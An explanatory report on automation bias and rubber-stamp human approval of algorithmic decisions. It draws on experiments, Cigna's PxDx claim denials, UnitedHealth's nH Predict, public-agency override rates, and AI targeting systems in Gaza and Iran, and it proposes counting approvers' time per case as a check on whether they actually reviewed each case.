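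**Unused skills decay**, which makes these problems worse over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Operators who have only watched a process also lose track of the situation and must reconstruct what has happened before stepping in. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job alongside an AI agent may never acquire the skill at all.

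Direct measurements of skill decay are less common than experiments on bad advice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI assistance for other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. But if the doctors did lose some skill, they also became less able to tell when the AI had missed something.

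### Decisions about the use of force

Most of these experiments tested students in simulators or doctors reading images. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After some practice, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

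People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers. Hardly anyone drops an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so people probably gave way to the advice in nearly half of the disagreements. They did so more often on harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge produces overconfidence in AI, while more knowledge brings an awareness of its limits. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since the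 advice was sometimes right.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid by having participants decide whether to fire a missile, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire. The robot said it could be wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants that its opinions were random.

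In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent of such cases. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine displayed its response in a text box.

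All of these participants had given an answer before the robot spoke. A record of the approver's independent first opinion would therefore show that the approver had thought about the case, but not that they kept that opinion after seeing the machine's answer. Participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answers, averaging 49 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who did not defer.

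Participants could no longer check the symbol because it had vanished, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and believes the robot is better has good reason to defer, so it would be unfair to call this laziness. Their mistake was to believe it without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real targeting procedures, and they did not test soldiers. Its closest real counterpart may be an approver who has only a confidence score and a blurred picture to consult.

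### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total. The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects, classifies them as aircraft or missiles and as friendly or hostile, and shows the result to its crew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friend from foe. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and was made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

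That practice makes it difficult to treat the shootdowns as a plain case of automation bias, because a crew taught to rely on the automatic classification is following procedure when it does so. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the commanders who wrote them. The experiments do suggest why a crew would have found the practice hard to resist. A crew under threat has seconds to act, little independent evidence about a dot on a screen, and a strong reason to fear ignoring a real missile.

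Crews can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### People who did not defer

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In experiments with 605 and 904 members of the public and 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil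 servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in childcare benefits had made them alert to such bias.

This is good evidence that officials do not defer more to machines than to people, but it does not show that they judge each case independently. An official who defers to every adviser would also treat the two alike, and would be no better a check on the machine than one who defers only to it. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues found something like this general deference among doctors. The doctors received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate under either label.

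Evidence from real work is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff at an American child-protection hotline used software to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software miscalculate some of its risk scores. The staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the cases. This comes close to meeting the would-have-refused test, because the machine's error changed what the staff did.

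Military training may help as well. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. On rounds where the answer could be checked against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Training is only one possible reason, because the cadets were better at the task in practice and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

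Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, which they take as evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm that deserves trust. That figure is doubtful. The number of cases is close to what the design would produce if every checkable round with AI advice were counted, so some of the "rejections" may come from people who already had the right answer and kept it.

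A 2024 trial with 50 doctors gives firmer evidence that people leave good advice unused. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could consult a language model had a median score of 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for doctors with only ordinary resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to the model therefore barely improved the doctors' scores, although some may simply have asked it poor questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest improvement.

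Two further results are only weak evidence that experts catch a machine's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of tumour-cell percentage with AI help. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 cases, about 7 per cent, and from wrong to right in 29. The remaining 93 per cent were not all cases of experts resisting bad advice, because the AI was sometimes right or agreed with the expert. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors had evidently not copied its text wholesale, but the result does not show whether they would have caught a serious error in it.

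### Conditions that separate the results

The people who resisted bad advice usually had another source of evidence and some reason to look at it. The hotline staff had details from the caller, and the Dutch participants had contrary information in front of them. Skitka's students chose sensibly when the scenario presented the gauges and the computer side by side, but badly when they had to check the gauges on their own initiative. Holbrook's participants had nothing to consult and deferred the most of any group asked to reconsider an answer. The mammogram readers are an exception, because they deferred even with the evidence in front of them. But reading a mammogram takes judgement, and the image can't show that a suggestion is wrong as clearly as a gauge can.

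People who are confident in their own ability also seem to defer less. In the nine-country study, people who had done well in practice switched to the machine's answer less often, and very experienced radiologists kept to their own judgement more often than beginners. An approver who could do the job without the machine has their own answer to compare with the machine's. Skill decay therefore makes checks worse and also removes a reason to disagree.

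*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people for a decision has been found to reduce it. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it did not make experts follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further off. In the false-confirmation research, time pressure weakened the effect. Approvers need more time if they can't read the file in the time they have, but more time alone will not make them look for reasons to refuse.

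The studies also disagree partly because they compared different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine adviser with a human one, Dratsch and colleagues compared good advice with bad, and the trial with 50 doctors compared access to a model with no access. All three results can be true at once, because an official may treat software and colleagues alike, follow confident but wrong advice from either, and ignore a helpful program that has to be opened in another window. For approvals, the comparison between good and bad advice matters most because it corresponds to the catch rate.

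A typical approval queue has most of the conditions that produce deference. The recommendation comes first, the machine is nearly always right, refusing takes longer than approving, and the approver no longer does the underlying work. The queue also runs for years, whereas most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two. The hotline shows that an approval system doesn't have to be like this, but its staff spoke to callers and knew things the software did not.

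### What sincere effort is worth as evidence

Suppose the 400-a-day office has hired enough staff to give every file five minutes, and one approver reads each file through and sincerely believes that she would notice a mistake. She is not rubber-stamping on instruction, and if something goes wrong she deserves less blame than a colleague who never opened the files. But neither her reading nor her confidence shows that she would have refused a bad case. The students in Skitka's study had clear orders to verify and still followed more than half of the wrong instructions.

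An inspector can learn more from how an approver works than from how hard she tries. Useful questions include whether she reads the bank statements before or after the risk score, whether she consults anything the machine did not produce, and when she last handled a case from start to finish. Good answers make it more likely that she is making the decision herself, but they do not prove it, because even very experienced radiologists, looking directly at the evidence, were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion they were given was wrong.

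The inspector also can't use these experiments to conclude that her approvals are nominal. The results are averages for particular people doing particular tasks, and they range from staff noticing a faulty score unprompted to students following every false instruction. She could be at either end of that range, and her own account isn't enough to tell where she falls.

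## Checking whether approvers in companies and public agencies had time to decide

An inspector who cannot rely on an approver's own account can start with three counts that require no account from anyone:

time per case = approvers × working hours ÷ cases

For the office that handles 400 cases a day, dividing the approvers' total working time by the number of cases gives an average of 72 seconds per case. An inspector can get the number of approvers and their hours from payroll records, and the number of cases from the software that distributes them. The inspector does not have to open a case file or judge how diligent anyone was.

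The result is the most time that approvers could have spent on an average case. Breaks, meetings and training reduce it, and an organisation can inflate it by listing people who never work on the queue, so the inspector should count only the hours staff had free for reviewing. The count should include the hours of anyone who examined the same cases earlier, such as a nurse who reads each file before a doctor signs it.

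The inspector can find out how long a proper review takes by timing several competent people on a sample of old files. Dividing the time available by the time needed gives the largest share of cases that could have had a proper review. In the office that handles 400 cases a day, if each case needs five minutes, that share is 24 per cent.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-known example of this calculation comes from American health insurance. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer may reject it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to review these claims and approve any refusal to pay.

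In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these refusals. A team at Cigna had listed tests and procedures, and the illnesses for which the company would pay for each. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared incoming claims with the list. If the diagnosis on a claim matched the procedure, Cigna could pay automatically. If not, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.

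According to former employees, the directors signed these denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Patients then received a letter under a medical director's name saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Internal documents seen by the reporters show more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one full-time doctor. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. If that doctor worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else, each claim got at most 9.6 seconds on average.

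The 1.2-second figure is a reported measurement, which Cigna disputes. The 9.6-second figure is calculated only from the number of denials and the length of a working month, so it would hold even if the reported measurement were wrong. A doctor who worked twice the normal hours would still have had less than 20 seconds per claim.

The caseloads come from a spreadsheet listing how many PxDx cases each medical director handled. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these were all denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. Three directors handled at least 264,000 cases over the two months. Even the one with the fewest cases, more than 63,000, had at most about 18 seconds for each.

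Whether this was enough time depends on what a proper review involves. The table assumes that each doctor works 160 hours a month and reviews only PxDx claims.

| Time a proper review takes | Most claims one doctor could review in a month, out of 60,000 | Doctors needed for 300,000 claims in two months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 57,600 (96%) | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 19,200 (32%) | 8 |
| 1 minute | 9,600 (16%) | 16 |
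| 5 minutes | 1,920 (3%) | 79 |

The former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors. He also said that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed the PxDx denials.

Cigna's own estimates suggest why it did not hire them. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list, and estimated in a presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At a few hundred dollars each, proper reviews would have cost more than they saved. If the figures are right, the lack of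 review was part of the design.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a later statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, and that the review does not deny anyone care because it follows treatment. A patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill.

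Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx, describing the system as a way to check whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other. It argues that its directors could work efficiently because they relied on policies developed from published medical research.

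This argument has some merit. A doctor who handles the same blood test every day knows the policy by heart and can quickly see that a diagnosis code is not on the list. Ten seconds may be enough for that task. The medical judgement would then be in the policy, and the doctor would only be confirming that the software had applied it correctly.

But the people who wrote the policy judged a type of claim, not a particular patient. ProPublica describes a man in Maryland with persistent bone pain, whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One reversal doesn't show how often the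 list was wrong, but in this case the medical record contained the information needed to decide the claim correctly.

Two former Cigna doctors also said that the claims marked for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. If so, the directors lacked information as well as time, and giving them five minutes per claim with the same screen would have raised the calculated review time without making their decisions much better.

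Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of them to do so. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for the patients suing Cigna, gives an appeal rate of 0.2 per cent, but that figure comes from data on insurance marketplace plans, not PxDx. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee chair's observation that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval. About 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. This success rate can't be used as an error rate for PxDx, because it concerns a different type of request and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

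### What the court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

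Cigna argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide whether treatment was necessary, because medical directors used PxDx. Drozd rejected this, saying the plans' wording could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per request, as alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm. This uses the time check as a legal argument, but nobody has yet proved the 1.2-second figure in court.

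Three of the six plaintiffs could continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and two of those three could also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He allowed them to amend the complaint, but they chose not to.

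The other three plaintiffs dropped out of the surviving claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs believed that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but had no evidence to contradict the statement. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that in other cases too, some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be hard.

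A ruling of this type does not decide whether the plaintiffs are right (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) has since admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", although a procedure that compares codes with a list is one in the ordinary sense of the word. It also denies the paragraph of the complaint that gives the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds. Those figures, and the account of doctors signing batches without opening files, still rest on leaked documents and the word of former employees.

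By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other patients, and allowing written arguments on that request until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut has the same witnesses. If either case reaches trial, the documents and testimony could replace the leaked averages with direct evidence of what the directors opened and for how long.

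The Cigna case is a partial counterexample to the claim that nominal approval cannot be detected. A caseload and a month's working hours are enough to show that one doctor could not have done more than glance at each of 60,000 claims. But the caseload became public only because somebody leaked it. The patients had letters signed by a doctor, and a single letter does not show that the same doctor signed tens of thousands of others that month.

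### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns a problem that the calculation would probably miss. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The estates of patients whose coverage ended early accuse UnitedHealth of breach of contract and bad faith, among other things, for relying on AI to refuse care, according to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, an entry in a database of health lawsuits.

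The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep each patient's stay within 1 per cent of the software's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would leave less than five hours' leeway in either direction. An employee under such a target could spend a whole morning on one patient's file, which would look like ample time to decide, and still have no real authority to reject the prediction.

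The complaint also alleges that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients challenged were reversed. By the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, so the figure covers perhaps 2 denials in 1,000 and is not an error rate for the software, though commentators often cite it as one. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations about the software are true.

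### Laws that require a physician's decision

California had a human-approval rule for insurers well before the current concern about AI. Section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on this rule for their unfair-competition claim.

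Cigna argued that ERISA overrides state law on this point, as it does for many state rules that affect employee benefit plans. Drozd disagreed because ERISA makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. He reasoned that the California rule changes what insurers may sell, because Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in exchange for letting something other than a health professional decide. Other states could use his reasoning to defend similar laws, although it does not bind other courts.

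States have since passed laws aimed directly at software. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on any other source's recommendation.

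Arizona's wording comes closest to describing a real decision, and it would be hard to reconcile with signing claims 50 at a time. But none of the three laws states how long a review must take or requires insurers to publish the number of denials each doctor signs, so a regulator has to ask for the counts. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. The regulator could easily decide which insurers to investigate first by dividing each director's hours by the number of denials they signed.

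### Override rates in public agencies

Public agencies sometimes also disclose the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that approvers reject or change. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a 24-question interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, published official figures showing that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

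Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software proposes a risk level, which affects how much protection the victim receives. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

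These two rates are not directly comparable. A Polish clerk could move a person in any direction, whereas a Spanish officer who thinks the software has overstated the risk cannot lower it. Some of the 95 per cent may therefore be cases in which the officer disagreed but could not change the result. Neither rate shows by itself that staff had stopped making decisions.

Outsiders also can't tell from an override rate whether staff had time to decide. The agency would have to publish its caseload and staff hours as well. Two Polish clerks could each change the result once in 170 cases, even if one had just interviewed each person for half an hour and the other had seen only a profile on a screen. The interview counts as time spent on the case only if the clerk could use what the person said to reconsider the profile.

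### Faster work without more reversals

Less time per case does not always lead to worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the firm's software doubled per developer, but the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

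This is a warning against treating speed as proof of nominal approval. An inspector who saw only that the number of changes had doubled could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the firm's reviewers had stopped checking them properly. If the reviewers had been barely coping before and had started approving changes without proper checks, one might expect more faulty changes to get in and more reversals to follow, but that did not happen. The reviewers may have become more efficient, or the code may have become easier to check.

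But the result doesn't show that the reviewers were making real decisions. The share of reversals would also stay stable if the AI wrote good code and nobody read it. Reversals count only the faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. A constant share of a larger total also means more reversals. If a firm that used to merge 100 changes and revert 2 now merges 200 in the same time, it reverts 4.

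The finding also shouldn't be applied to Cigna. Doubled output halves the review time per change only if total review hours stay the same, and the software firm's reviewers may have worked longer. Even halving the time is a small cut compared with going from a few minutes to a few seconds. Software firms can also run automatic tests on a change and undo it if it fails in use. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test may never learn of its mistake if the patient pays the bill without appealing.

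### When the calculation finds enough time

The calculation is strongest when approvers had far less time than any plausible estimate of what they needed. Nobody can read a medical file in 9.6 seconds, so an inspector does not need to know whether a proper review takes four minutes or six. When 72 seconds are available, the inspector needs careful timings of real work. Either way, the conclusion is about the cases as a whole and does not show which ones lacked a proper review.

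A figure that shows approvers had enough time is much less informative. If Cigna had hired the 79 doctors it would have needed to give each of 300,000 claims five minutes, the calculation would show no problem, even if every doctor signed the day's claims in batches before nine o'clock and spent the rest of the day on something else.

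## Checking what approvers did in the wars in Gaza and Iran

An inspector at an insurance company can compare doctors' hours with the claims they signed, but armies usually keep both their staffing and their target files secret. The public knows about approvals in Gaza and Iran from anonymous witnesses, official statements and leaked findings, which deserve different amounts of trust. An officer who approved strikes has first-hand knowledge, though readers can't question an anonymous witness. A spokesperson speaks on the record but usually describes the official procedure, which staff may not have followed. Much of the evidence on Iran is weaker still, because it consists of second-hand reports of unpublished documents.

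### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what is publicly known about approvals in Gaza comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose testimony two Israel-based outlets published in April 2024. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up by one of those outlets, +972 Magazine, summarises their testimony. The army used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A tracking system known as "Where's Daddy?" then let the army strike them at home, along with their families and often their neighbours. A separate system, the Gospel, picks out buildings that supposedly serve a military purpose.

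In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott infers from both sides' public statements how the software probably works. Intelligence staff describe what a Hamas member looks like in the data, and Lavender finds people who fit. If the description asked only for a man of fighting age with a connection to someone in Hamas's administration, it would pick out a great many civilians. The officers alleged that the army's cyber-intelligence unit loosened the actual criteria in the first weeks of the war, and that Lavender then marked 37,000 men as potential targets. The Gospel seems to work similarly for places. If several intelligence reports on a militant mention the same address, the software suggests that address, which may well be the family home.

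Both systems support targeting, so any human decision came between the recommendation and the strike. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, an analyst reads the system's report and decides whether it describes a legitimate target, and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm the strike.

The officers described much less thorough checks. They admitted to spending about 20 seconds before approving a strike, although they knew Lavender was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases even by its own loose criteria. Many checked only that the target was a man.

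If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it. An officer checking that the target was a man would presumably have refused a woman, so the check could stop some errors. But it did little to establish whether the person was a fighter, which was what the officer was supposed to do. If Lavender wrongly marked ten people in every 100 and nine of those ten were men, the check would catch one error and miss nine. An auditor who saw the occasional refusal might still take it as a sign that someone was judging the cases.

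Longer reviews were possible even with a list this long. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At an hour each, they take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in about a month. If the army did not have 100 suitable analysts to spare, it could have struck fewer people or waited longer.

### Where the accounts of Gaza conflict

In a reply to The Guardian that Elliott quotes, the Israeli military said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe the software's output as a very preliminary stage. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations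 in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject a target and send it back.

| Point | The six officers | The military and the two academics | Could both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A machine that generates human targets | A database that cross-references intelligence | Yes, because software can store data on people and also pick some of them out |
| What a mark means | In practice, enough for a strike after a brief look | No confirmation that the person is a militant | Only if staff departed from the official procedure |
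| Length of review | About 20 seconds | No explicit denial of the figure, but the process draws on several sources | Yes, if somebody had already examined those sources |
| Power to refuse | Reviewers acted as a "rubber stamp" | Lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets | Yes, if practice differed between units, weeks or types of target |

The serious disagreement between the military and the officers is over how much weight a mark carried as evidence, because 20 seconds is far too little time for review if the mark was the only evidence. Elliott's explanation is that the military describes how the tools and procedures should work, while the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks of a violent and unexpected war. On this view, analysts relied on software designed to help them instead of doing their own analysis.

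A former military lawyer named Cox objected strongly in the comments on Elliott's article. Cox had reviewed thousands of target files and wrote that raising concerns had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. But Cox also argued that a lawyer need not see every file, that intelligence and operations staff work better together, and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily. Cox knows how such reviews work in general but has no connection with the Israeli military, so the objection is more relevant to Elliott's reasoning than to what happened in Gaza.

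The officers' testimony is fairly good evidence that 20-second approvals took place. The officers described conduct that reflects badly on themselves and their colleagues, and the military did not explicitly deny the figure. The testimony is much weaker evidence of how common such approvals were, because six officers' experience does not cover every unit or the whole war.

Case files could settle most of this dispute. If analysts did independent work, the files should contain their notes, material that did not come from Lavender, and timestamps from before the final sign-off. As Elliott describes them, neither the officers' account nor the military's reply includes such files.

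In June 2026 a coalition of civil society groups extended the accusation from Gaza to Iran, warning that a human in the loop risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greatly increased speed, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). The coalition is campaigning for a cause, so its statement is better evidence of the objection than of what any reviewer did. Five people familiar with the matter said that the Israeli and American militaries were both using Maven, an American system, in their operations against Iran, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

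### Maven and the official position

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find militants' hideouts in drone footage. The software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The software also identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes a route and munitions. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

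Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and other companies in its place. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, and Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

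Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. In a video briefing on 11 March, he said that AI tools sift large amounts of data so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets by itself and that human commanders decide every strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the war's most notorious strike, on a school in Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

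These statements are probably true, but they reveal little about the quality of the decisions. A commander who approves a list without reading it has also made the final decision, in the sense that no missile flies until he or she agrees. Petraeus was also stating a belief from outside the chain of command.

An earlier strike illustrates how little a commander may have to go on. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book about Maven to describe the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance equipment was pointed at Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A human gave the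 order, but Shabibi's account does not establish what the commander could see apart from the detection, or whether there was time to look for anything else.

### What the number of targets can show

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran. The civil society coalition counted nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first 48 hours. Critics cite these figures as evidence that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly.

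A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel. The times available per target below assume that each team works round the clock in shifts and that each target goes to one team.

| Teams working in parallel | Time each team has per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours |

The Pentagon has tens of thousands of people who could in principle do this work, so the pace alone doesn't show whether the review was careful or didn't happen at all. The calculation settled the question for Cigna because the reporters knew how many claims a single doctor had signed. Nobody has published how many decisions each person at CENTCOM approved.

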